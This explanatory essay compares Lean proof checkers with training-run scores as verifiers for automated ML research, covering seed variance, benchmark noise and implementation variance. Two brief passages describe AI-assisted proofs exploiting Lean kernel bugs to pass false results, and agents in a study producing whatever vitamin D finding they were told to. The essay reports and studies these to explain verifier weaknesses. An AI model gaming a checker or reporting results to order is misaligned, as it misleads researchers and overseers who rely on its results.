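# Experiment outcomes as noisy verifiers for automated machine learning research

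## What a proof checker guarantees and what an experiment measures

Automated machine learning research uses AI systems to do the work of a machine learning researcher. The system proposes a change to the way a model learns, writes the code for it, trains a model with it and keeps the change if the score improves. A system that produces ideas faster than people can read them needs an automatic way to identify the good ones, and the experiment's score is usually the only automatic test it has.

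A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate, such as a proof or a research idea. It can accept a candidate that lacks the property it should check for (a false acceptance) or reject one that has it (a false rejection). Mathematics has an unusually good verifier in the proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal proof. AI systems now use proof checkers to produce results that no human has read in full. Machine learning research uses experiments as verifiers, but they are much less reliable than proof checkers.

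### How a proof checker works

Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, contains one of the most widely used proof checkers. A user gives it a formal statement, which is a mathematical claim in Lean's own notation, and a proof. People and AI systems almost always write the proof as tactics, short commands that make Lean search for the detailed steps, and Lean assembles the results into one long expression that contains every step. A separate and much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that expression. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a teaching text from Peano Lab, explains that nobody has to trust the search, because a bug in a tactic may produce a faulty proof but the kernel will reject it. The kernel is short enough for a person to read, and a member of Lean's discussion forum put it at "a couple of thousand lines of C++ code" (Zulip Chat Archive,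 2024).

The kernel treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. Suppose a proof applies an expression h, of type "P implies Q", to an expression p. The kernel checks that p has type P. If it does, the kernel assigns the type Q to the result; otherwise, the check fails. The kernel works through the whole expression this way, then compares the type it has computed with the formal statement. The verdict doesn't depend on chance, the author's reputation or the plausibility of the argument, so the same file always gets the same verdict. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for research, describes a proof assistant as "a sound, deterministic verifier", where "sound" means that it accepts only what follows from the axioms.

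A rejection by the kernel is much less informative than an acceptance. The kernel rejects an unfinished proof of a true theorem, and it may occasionally reject a valid proof because its test for whether two expressions are equal is sound but incomplete (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). The person writing the proof can fix a false rejection with little effort by spelling out another step and resubmitting.

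The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers, gives an idea of how long a proof such a checker can handle. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for any human to check, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.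 The proof had also passed Lean's kernel and several other checkers, some written in other programming languages. The kernel does only the last of these jobs, and the others are needed because a correct check can still mislead.

### Where the guarantee stops

Every Lean proof rests on axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard ones. It tells users to print the axioms behind any theorem they care about, because an author can declare extra ones or leave a proof unfinished, which Lean also records as an axiom. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or disguise what they prove. For these it recommends a stricter procedure in which users write the statement in a trusted file, build the proof in a sandbox, export it, and check the export against the trusted statement.

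The guarantee also depends on the kernel's own code, because trust in a formal proof reduces to trust in the program that checks it, according to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software. *Lean4Lean* (2024) states that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during Lean 3's release history, but that developers introduced some in Lean 4 when they extended the kernel to improve speed and add features.

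In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a number sequence. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a bug in how Lean's kernel handled one class of definitions, according to an extract from the developers' account that skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. The bug let through a proof of False, from which any theorem follows. Kumar had at first announced the disproof as real, according to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026). If so, a search for anything Lean would accept had found a bug in Lean that he was not looking for.

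A second checker helps, within limits. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that the independent checker nanoda did not share this bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. In September the developers closed three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference reports that nanoda also accepted the false proof from one of them. Another worked because of how the kernel stored earlier results, which could make its decision on whether two expressions were equal depend on what it had compared before.

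*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a proof checker that now comes with Lean. Claude wrote the code under heavy human supervision, along with a formal proof that anything the checker accepts is consistent if set theory is consistent. Compiler bugs could still break this guarantee, so the team made a second version in Rust, where the same compiler bug is very unlikely to occur. All three September exploits needed deliberately constructed input. When someone is simply trying to prove a theorem, the kernel's false acceptance rate is close to zero.

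Improving the kernel does not help when the formal statement does not say what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a theorem that uses it can be true in Lean but false as a mathematician would read it. A more common problem is that the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discussed what such code does and does not show in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, he counted about 38 of 290 results with this problem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

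Experts can also agree on what a theorem says but disagree about whether it settles the question. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, criticizes OpenAI's proof about the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a basis of particle physics. The post objects that the proof's code establishes a weak sort of existence that the official description of the prize problem expressly excludes. A kernel can't resolve this objection, because it checks whether the proof establishes the statement, not whether the statement answers the prize problem.

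### One cycle of machine learning research

The research cycle starts with an idea, such as a different rule for lowering the learning rate towards the end of training. The system turns the idea into a program, usually by editing a working training script. It then runs the program to train a model and reads off a score.

The usual score for a language model is its loss. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 3.27 means that the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 3.8 per cent. The loss on the text that the model learns from is called the training loss. It can fall merely because the model memorises that text, so researchers choose between candidates using a validation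 set, which is data they keep out of training. Other projects score a model by benchmark accuracy, the share of questions in a fixed test that it answers correctly.

A score means little until it is compared with the score of the baseline, the unchanged method run under the same conditions. The score also depends on the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the model's initial weights and the order of the data. *AutoScientists* (2026), a paper on teams of research agents, points out that the same program run with two different seeds gives two different scores.

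After the comparison comes the decision. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) writes it as an inequality. If P is the current program, ΔP the proposed edit and L the validation loss, the system accepts the edit if and only if

L(P + ΔP) < L(P).

Each candidate trains for a fixed time, 300 seconds in some experiments and 600 in others. At 300 seconds per run, one machine completes 288 runs in a day.

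*Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a test of research agents on medical tasks, includes the same loop as instructions to an agent: get a simple baseline working, make one focused change, run it, record the results, keep the change only if the validation score beats the best so far, and otherwise revert it exactly. The best version so far, called the champion, is the baseline for the next change. In the industrial system of *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), several candidates run in parallel against one champion, which stays fixed until the round ends. Some designs add a check that is not used in the search. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the agent may consult one score as often as it wants, and a separate held-out test measures whether the gain also appears on other data.

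### What a score verifies

An experiment comes close to a proof checker when the claim is only that a program got a certain score in a particular run. Suppose a changed program ends its run with a validation loss of 3.27, and the baseline ended at 3.29. Anyone with the saved model and the validation set can compute the changed program's loss again and get 3.27. The result may differ in a late decimal place because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order.

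Researchers run the experiment to find out whether the idea improves large models, and drawing that conclusion from the result takes several inferences. The changed program has to score better on average, not just with this seed. The gain has to come from the idea rather than from an accident of how the system programmed it, and it has to be more than the luckiest of many tries. It also has to hold in a model that may be thousands of times larger than the one in the experiment.

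A proof checker checks a general claim directly. A proof that there are infinitely many primes covers all primes, so the kernel doesn't test a sample of them. A training run checks only a single instance, and someone then infers the general claim from it.

Two sources of error affect that conclusion, and they need different remedies. The improvement D that a system observes in one comparison is a sum:

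D = δ + b + ε.

Here δ is the effect, the true difference in average score between the changed method and its baseline, ε is random error that varies with the seeds, and b is systematic error that is the same in every repetition. Systematic error might come from a badly tuned baseline, or from validation text that leaked into the training data and that one method memorises better than the other. If the system repeats the comparison n times with new seeds and averages the results, the typical size of the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred repetitions cut it to a tenth. The systematic error does not shrink, so repetition makes the researcher more confident in a number that is still wrong by b.

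A kernel has practically no random error, so rerunning a faulty one gives the same wrong verdict every time. Only a checker with different faults helps, which is why the Lean developers collect alternative checkers. A training run has both kinds of error, and random error alone makes the rule "accept if the loss is lower" unreliable. If a change has no effect and the old and new programs each run once with a fresh seed, the new one has the lower loss half the time, so the rule accepts about half of all such changes. It can just as easily reject a good change because of an unlucky seed. Someone whose Lean proof is rejected knows that it failed and can repair it, whereas a research loop reverts the change and moves on, and nobody may ever learn that the idea was good.

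### From kernels to training runs

AI systems also use verifiers that fall between proof checkers and experiments. One can order them by how much chance affects the check and by how much of the claim the check leaves untested.

The proof kernel is the most reliable verifier, followed by the exact evaluation of a mathematical construction. Ding and colleagues note that AlphaTensor, a system that searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, accepted only algebraically valid schemes. The check multiplies the scheme out and compares the result with the true product. For that one scheme, the check is as firm as a proof if the evaluation code is right, but that code has usually had far less scrutiny than a kernel.

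Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, rank third. They normally give the same result each time, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. A sorting program that passes ten tests may still fail on an empty list, or may have the ten answers hard-coded.

The measured running time of code varies partly by chance. The same program takes longer when the machine is busy or hot, so one measurement is weak evidence, but repeating it takes only seconds. A systematic error can remain even after repeated measurements, because code that is fastest on one processor may be slow on another.

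A training run, the last of these verifiers, gives results that vary randomly, as the timings of code do, but each repetition takes far more compute, and the measurement is the furthest from the claim it is used to support. People still use training runs as verifiers because they are often the only relevant test. Eureka, a system in the survey by Ding and colleagues, uses a language model to write reward functions (the code that scores an agent's behaviour during training) and keeps only those that measurably improve training.

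Some verifiers are worse than experiments. The survey ranks human judgement, weak signals and a model's opinion lowest, and cites a finding from work on ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it graded them. A noisy training run at least measures something outside the language model that proposed the idea. By contrast, developers can train models directly on the kernel's verdicts because it almost never accepts an invalid proof.

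### Does the success of coding agents carry over?

AI agents have done very well at writing software, but Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that one cannot expect the same in empirical science. In software, each attempt is immediately checked against tests and specifications, so every round rules out wrong programs. In biology or medicine, only new experiments can rule out wrong answers. An agent that has only an existing dataset can endlessly vary the statistical model, the sample and the adjustments, and each variation adds another plausible explanation. Fa and Culjak conclude that the output of such agents is only a hypothesis until experiments confirm it.

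In one demonstration, two agents analyzed the same American health survey from 2017–2018. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other was told to find no correlation. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, and each reported the result it was told to find. The first agent reported that depression scores fall by 0.045 points for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068, p = 0.0006). The second reported a rise equivalent to 0.005 points per 10 nmol/L, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.060.

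The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the first agent's units, the second agent's interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060. This includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the first. The demonstration still shows that an agent can produce a "significant" or a "null" headline on request from the same data, which is enough for Fa and Culjak's purpose.

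Fa and Culjak's argument is aimed at agents that cannot run experiments, but a machine learning agent can. It can change one line of a program, hold everything else fixed, and train both versions, which is the kind of intervention they demand, and it can do so repeatedly. In *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), a project on transmission power in mobile networks, a complete training run takes one to two minutes on an ordinary processor. Before each run, the agent states one hypothesis and the observation that would disprove it. The researchers ran identical programs repeatedly to measure how much the score varies by itself, and the agent commits a change only if the gain exceeds that variation, ±0.0005 on a scale where the conventional algorithm scores 1.485. At the end, they scored the best program once more on fresh data. Few medical researchers could repeat a trial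 this easily. Fa and Culjak expect the problem to fade once agents run their own laboratories, and machine learning agents can already run their experiments on a computer.

The reply is a good one for random error, but repeating a run does not correct a badly tuned baseline. It also gives an agent more results to pick from, which restores some of the freedom that the vitamin D agents had. Two-minute runs are possible because the models are small, and a company that trains a very large model will rarely do it twice to check one idea. Outsiders often lack what they need to repeat even the short runs. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 per cent had public code, but only 38 per cent had public seeds or execution records, which outsiders need to reproduce a run.

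## Variation between runs that differ only in their random seed

A researcher can estimate the random error in a comparison by training the same program several times with different seeds. The standard deviation of the scores is the noise floor. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average. A lucky run can easily produce an apparent gain of one standard deviation, and the number of runs needed to confirm a real gain rises steeply as the gain gets smaller.

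Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, noticed this problem early. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Reinforcement learning is especially noisy because a program's early behaviour affects the data it learns from later. A language model normally trains on a fixed body of text, so its loss varies much less between seeds, but the improvements researchers look for are also small.

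### Where the randomness comes from

The seed sets the model's initial weights, which are random because units in a layer that started with identical weights would receive identical updates and never learn different things. The program also shuffles the training data and feeds it to the model in batches, so the seed determines which examples come early, when the learning rate is high, and which come late. Some programs make other random choices, such as which parts of the network to switch off at each step.

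A seed controls only the choices that the programmer connected to it. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, the seed set the initial weights but did not affect how the data was shuffled, so all three runs in each group trained on the examples in the same order. The paper discloses this in its appendix and treats the spread it reports, 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model, as a lower bound.

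Hardware can add randomness that no seed controls. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many threads, and in some operations it adds the partial results in whatever order the threads finish. Two runs with the same seed can therefore differ in the last digit of some numbers after a single step. Developers can often force a fixed order, but this usually slows the run.

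The test also adds variation because it has a limited number of questions. A model that would correctly answer 70 per cent of all possible questions of some kind may get 68 or 72 per cent right on a particular set of 1,000.

### How small differences grow during training

A difference in the last digit does not stay there, because every step of training starts from the weights that the previous step produced. If θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate and g for the gradient (the direction in which the loss on the current batch rises fastest), one step of the simplest training rule is

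θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ(θₜ).

Suppose two runs see the same batches but their weights differ by a tiny amount d. To a first approximation, the next step changes that difference to

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh) dₜ,

where h is the curvature of the loss in the direction in which the runs differ. The difference shrinks if ηh lies between 0 and 2. It grows if the loss curves downwards, which makes h negative, or if it curves upwards so sharply that ηh exceeds 2. A network has millions of directions, and growth in a few of them is enough to separate the runs. A difference that grows by 1 per cent per step is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps and 440 million times as large after 2,000.

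Summers and Dinneen trained two networks from initial weights that differed in a single bit, and the networks' predictions differed as much as if the seeds had been entirely different. Jordan (2023) repeated the experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* and confirmed the result, but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

The single-bit result may explain why earlier researchers disagreed about which source of randomness matters most. In Jordan's summary of that work, some groups found that the initial weights matter more and others that the data order does. If any small difference can produce the full variation between runs, the total variation is not simply the sum of what each source contributes.

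Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured how much the validation loss of language models varies between seeds. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, five models in each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Their hardware was deterministic to the last bit, so it added no variation. If the two sources acted independently and their effects added, varying both would give √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. The measured 0.0082 is lower, as one would expect if either source alone produces most of the variation. But with only five runs, the 95% interval around 0.0082 is about 0.005 to 0.024, so the effects could still be independent and additive.

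Using the same seed for the old and new programs does not remove noise from the comparison. Changing the program usually disturbs the run much more than changing a single bit would, and the two runs soon diverge from each other. On deterministic hardware, repeating a run with the same seed gives exactly the same score, but this is not evidence of precision because both runs use the same random draw.

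Runs with different seeds also become more alike during parts of training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. After an initial phase of uniform predictions, the models converge sharply, diverge sharply, and then slowly converge again. Larger models reconverge faster, and the smaller ones never reconverge. The models agree sooner and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones.

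*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in models' answers to questions across a much larger set of fifty training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It measured agreement between the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two sets of answers match perfectly and 0 when they match no more often than chance. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. Most seeds of the same size nonetheless had similar average accuracy, so two runs can earn nearly the same score while disagreeing on many individual questions.

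### How much the loss varies

With a noise floor of 0.0082, two runs of identical code will differ by about 0.008 or more half the time if the losses follow a bell curve. So if a new method's loss is 0.005 lower in a single pair of runs, that is very weak evidence that the method works.

Figures for other language models are smaller. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 across five seeds for a model with 50 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens. The researchers had already subtracted their estimate of the noise due to the limited amount of validation text.

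*Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A model with 5.5 million parameters, trained from five sets of initial weights with the data order fixed, had an average perplexity of 13.85 and a standard deviation of 0.046. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives a spread in loss of about 0.0033. An earlier experiment in the same project used only seed 42. Running the other four seeds showed that 42 was the worst of the five, so the earlier result had made the method look slightly worse than it was.

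The largest of these three models has the largest noise floor, but the cause may be how it was trained. Kim and colleagues used less than one distinct token per parameter and repeated the text 16 times, whereas the OpenEuroLLM model had 120 tokens per parameter. The studies also differ in their data and settings, so we can't infer from them how the noise floor changes with model size.

A standard deviation also gives little information about rare failures. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their model size. They found two among the fifty, both at 410 million parameters, the largest size. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training. So two of the ten runs at that size went wrong, although all ten used the same code and settings.

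Failures can be more frequent when the training data is poor. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) examines the effect of deliberately mixing noise into the training text. It shows four runs that differed only in their seed, two of which diverged, meaning that their loss rose and stayed high. A run counted as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its earlier minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. The researchers estimated the divergence rate from 20 seeds per setting. None of the 20 runs on clean text diverged at any model size, although 20 successes would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent.

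### How much benchmark scores vary

Benchmark accuracy is often noisier than loss. Loss changes smoothly with the probabilities a model assigns, but a tiny change in two nearly equal probabilities can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Many benchmarks also have only a few hundred or a few thousand questions.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a common scale for academic comparisons of model designs. Scores on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, differed by up to 4 percentage points between seeds. They differed by up to 3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 1 to 3 points on most other multiple-choice and prediction tests. Scores varied more on tests in which the model had to write out an answer, by up to 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, which both ask for facts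 from a document. The variation was as large when Allen-Zhu fixed the data order and changed only the initial weights. He concludes that most differences between model designs are too small to detect at this scale, and that a gain of 2 points often comes from the seed alone.

These figures are differences between the best and worst runs, a range that grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the range averages 1.7 standard deviations with three runs and 2.8 with eight. A 4-point range therefore corresponds to a noise floor well below 4 points.

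Averaging several benchmarks reduces the noise because a lucky result on one partly cancels an unlucky result on another. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) took a model with 1.6 billion parameters that had completed 90 per cent of its training on 160 billion tokens, and finished the training three times, each time on different text. The three runs averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 over ten benchmarks, a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, although single benchmarks had standard deviations of up to 0.9.

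The figure of 0.1 understates the noise between independent runs. The three models shared their initial weights and the first 90 per cent of their data order, so anything that happened in that period, such as a loss spike, would have affected all three equally. The rest of training could separate them only slightly, because the learning rate had by then fallen to about 12 per cent of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose this design because one complete run took 1,536 H100 GPU-hours. The method they were testing raised the average by 1.0 point, ten times their estimate of the noise, so the gain could still be real if the true noise were two or three times higher than they estimated.

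Complete runs of a somewhat larger model varied more. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a model with 3 billion parameters learns better if it first trains on an artificial language of matching brackets. Three baseline runs with different seeds had benchmark averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a standard deviation of 0.25. The benchmarks differ from those of Gao and colleagues, so the comparison is rough.

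The bracket training raised the average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with the three seeds, so any one of them would have led to the same conclusion. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, and the baseline scores varied by 1.6 points. A researcher who used only one seed could have reported either that the bracket training harmed grammar or that it helped.

### Variation from the test and variation from training

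When one run scores higher than another, its model may be better, or it may only have done well on that particular test set. Jordan examined this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Earlier work had found runs with different seeds whose accuracy on these images differed by 1.3 points, while for most of the benchmark's history the two best methods had been less than 1 point apart.

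Jordan trained the same image classifier 60,000 times, with each run passing over the training data 64 times. Average accuracy was 94.42 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and some seeds reached more than 95 per cent. He then divided the test images into two halves. Runs that did well on one half did hardly better than average on the other, which suggests that lucky seeds did not produce much better models. The best quarter of runs on the first half beat the average of all runs by only 0.02 points on the second half, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

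His explanation is that each run makes nearly independent errors on the test images. Let eᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of the accuracy over n images is

(1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ).

An image that every run gets right adds nothing to this sum, and an image that half of them get wrong adds the most. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. In one pair of images, 36.2 per cent of the runs got the first right and 60.7 per cent got the second right. If the two results were independent, 21.97 per cent of the runs would get both right, and 21.83 per cent did.

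Jordan uses the small remainder that the formula does not explain to estimate how much the models would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images. That variance is about one-twentieth of the variance on the test set, for a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. Training many copies and keeping the best is therefore almost useless here. A single test score is still noisy, so a researcher comparing two methods needs more runs or more test images to measure a small difference between them.

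Jordan's conclusion does not hold for short training. When the classifier passed over the data only four times, the formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.22 points but the measured value was 0.56, because some runs had produced better models than others. He also found real differences in quality between runs when the learning rate was too high, when the test data came from a different source than the training data, and when he fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older language model. An automated search that trains each candidate for a few minutes may well produce such differences too.

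The argument also matters less for the loss of language models, because validation sets contain so many tokens. Kim and colleagues used 4 million. If two runs typically differ by 0.5 in their loss on a single token, and these differences are independent, their average losses would differ by only 0.5/√4,000,000, or 0.00025, far less than the spread of 0.0082 that Kim and colleagues measured. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true figure will be higher, but the OpenEuroLLM result also shows that seed variation remains after subtracting validation-set noise.

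In one recent case, most of the variation clearly came from training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training recipes, they trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed, and got accuracies of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every difference between recipes they had been interpreting, and they withdrew five conclusions they had written down.

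Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare the variation between their three training runs with sampling error, the amount by which a score would change if the test had a different thousand questions. They put sampling error at ±3.4 points and call the variation from training "roughly twice as large", but this compares the range of the three scores with a margin of error. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation from sampling is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation between the runs is 4.4 points, so the ratio of the two standard deviations is closer to 2.5. That ratio is very uncertain, because the 95% interval they give for the standard deviation between seeds is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Without the lowest-scoring run, the standard deviation between seeds would be only 0.14 points.

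Sampling error comes from the choice of test questions, which all runs share, so an unusually hard test lowers every score without spreading the scores apart. The noise that Jordan found comes from which of the difficult questions each run happens to get right. If errors are independent, this noise cannot be larger than the sampling error, because the sum in his formula is greatest when all questions are equally hard. For CIFAR-10, the sampling error is about 0.23 points and the spread between seeds is 0.15, so luck on individual images can account for the spread. In the Greek experiment, even the lower end of the interval for the spread between seeds, 2.3, exceeds the sampling error of 1.7, so the models must really have differed.

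The low run scored 35.6 on logic questions, against 56.2 and 54.0 for the other two, and 41 per cent of its answers lacked the final line that the prompt had asked for, against 10 and 3 per cent. Part of its loss of accuracy therefore came from not following the answer format. Other measurements barely differed between the three models. All three reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long. The noise floor thus depends on the metric as well as the model, and a researcher who has measured it for one metric cannot assume it is the same for another.

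### Measured noise floors

Few people have repeated complete training runs of large models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 210 billion tokens, but its intermediate checkpoints are not public. jkminder's *Scaling Ladder* includes 24 smaller models released for studying seed variation, with eight seeds at each of three sizes from 286 million to 897 million parameters. All of them were trained on 200 tokens per parameter, with most of the embedding tables left out of the parameter count, so they allow a cleaner test of whether noise falls with size than comparing the separate studies does.

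The table gives standard deviations except where marked "range". Benchmark figures are in percentage points. The conversion from perplexity to loss, the figure for the 3-billion-parameter model and the CIFAR-10 figure for new images are calculations from the published numbers.

| Model | What varied | Runs | Metric | Noise floor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5M parameters | Initial weights | 5 | Validation loss | 0.0033 | *Three-Phase Transformer* |
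| 50M, 6B tokens | Initial weights and data order | 5 | Validation loss, without validation-set noise | 0.0027 | *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* |
| 300M, 200M tokens | Initial weights and data order | 5 | Validation loss | 0.0082 | Kim and colleagues |
| 1.3B, 100B tokens | Seed | Several | LAMBADA accuracy | Range up to 4 | Allen-Zhu |
| 1.3B, 100B tokens | Seed | Several | FDA accuracy | Range up to 9 | Allen-Zhu |
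| 1.6B, 160B tokens | Text in the last 10% of training | 3 | Average of ten benchmarks | 0.1 (too low for independent runs) | Gao and colleagues |
| 3B | Seed | 3 | Benchmark average | 0.25 | *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* |
| 7B, images and text | Initial weights | 3 | Separate benchmarks | 0.1 to 1.1 | *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* |
| 35B, fine-tuned | Initial added weights and data order | 3 | Accuracy on Greek questions | 4.4 | Kirouane and Petrocheilos |
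| CIFAR-10 image classifier | Seed | 60,000 | Accuracy on the test set | 0.15 | Jordan |
| CIFAR-10 image classifier | Seed | 60,000 | Estimated accuracy on unlimited new images | 0.03 | Jordan |

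## Whether a score belongs to the idea or to its implementation

Repeating a run with new seeds measures how much one program's score varies. Researchers usually want to know about the idea behind the program, which many different programs could implement. Suppose the idea is to drop uninformative columns from a table before training a model. The programmer still has to decide how to measure how informative a column is and how many columns to drop. Two competent programmers may choose differently and get different scores.

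A bug can make a good idea score badly, and an unrelated implementation detail can make a useless one score well. For example, an agent testing a new kind of layer might also pick a better learning rate than the baseline's, and the score would rise even if the layer does nothing. Repeating the experiment with new seeds reveals neither error, because every run uses the same code. But if several programmers implement the idea independently, these errors differ between programs, and averaging the scores reduces their effect, just as it reduces seed noise.

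### Writing the same idea many times

*The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of program matters on 31 tabular classification tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits or faults in steel plates. The baseline was gradient boosting, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. A language model wrote each idea on a card that specified what a program had to do and what the programmer was free to choose. The researchers then kept the cards unchanged while a model wrote each program in a fresh session.

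The researchers used two processes for writing programs. The Bounded process allowed four model calls and two repairs. In the Agentic process, the model could read and edit files freely and typically took 11 turns. They assigned 3,048 programs over three rounds.

The main results come from the third and largest round, which had 1,968 new programs. It tested four ideas on each of 18 tasks: stopping training early, filtering out features, making the features uncorrelated (whitening), and switching to a classifier that compares examples by distance. For each idea and process, the researchers used five programs to choose between ideas and twelve fresh ones to check the choice on different data.

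Among programs that a model judged faithful to their card, the standard deviation of accuracy between programs for the same idea was 1.17 percentage points for Bounded programs and 0.98 for Agentic ones. Changing the seed affected accuracy much less. Across the three rounds and both processes, 69 to 83 per cent of programs had exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds.

The differences between the tabular programs also carried over to new data, so some programs really were better than others. A program that beat others with the same card on one part of the data tended to beat them on another part, with a correlation of 0.59 for Bounded and 0.68 for Agentic. By contrast, Jordan's image classifiers that did well by luck on the first half of their test had hardly any advantage on the second half.

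In many cases the variation was too small to matter. Ning and colleagues picked out a typical card about whitening the data in a handwriting task. Its twelve programs got between 86.25 and 87.5 per cent of 160 test items right, a difference of two items. The baseline got 91.25 per cent, so any of the twelve would have led a researcher to reject whitening for this task.

Other programs' scores were a very misleading measure of their ideas. On a task with five types of gesture, one program classified only 169 of 988 examples correctly, or 17 per cent, which is worse than random guessing and far below the baseline's 68 per cent. The program limited its solver to 300 iterations, and the solver reached this limit before converging in all ten parts of the problem. This early stopping, which had nothing to do with the card's idea, probably explains much of the poor score.

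Reading the code does not reliably catch such problems. Two model judges both approved a program that crashed when it ran because one of its functions had the wrong form, although they correctly identified all 288 deliberately wrong submissions in the third round, some of them empty and others written for a different card. Some failures did not come from the code. On a speech recognition task, 55 programs ran out of time, and 29 of them finished when the researchers ran fewer programs on the machine at once.

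### Keeping the winning program or rewriting the idea

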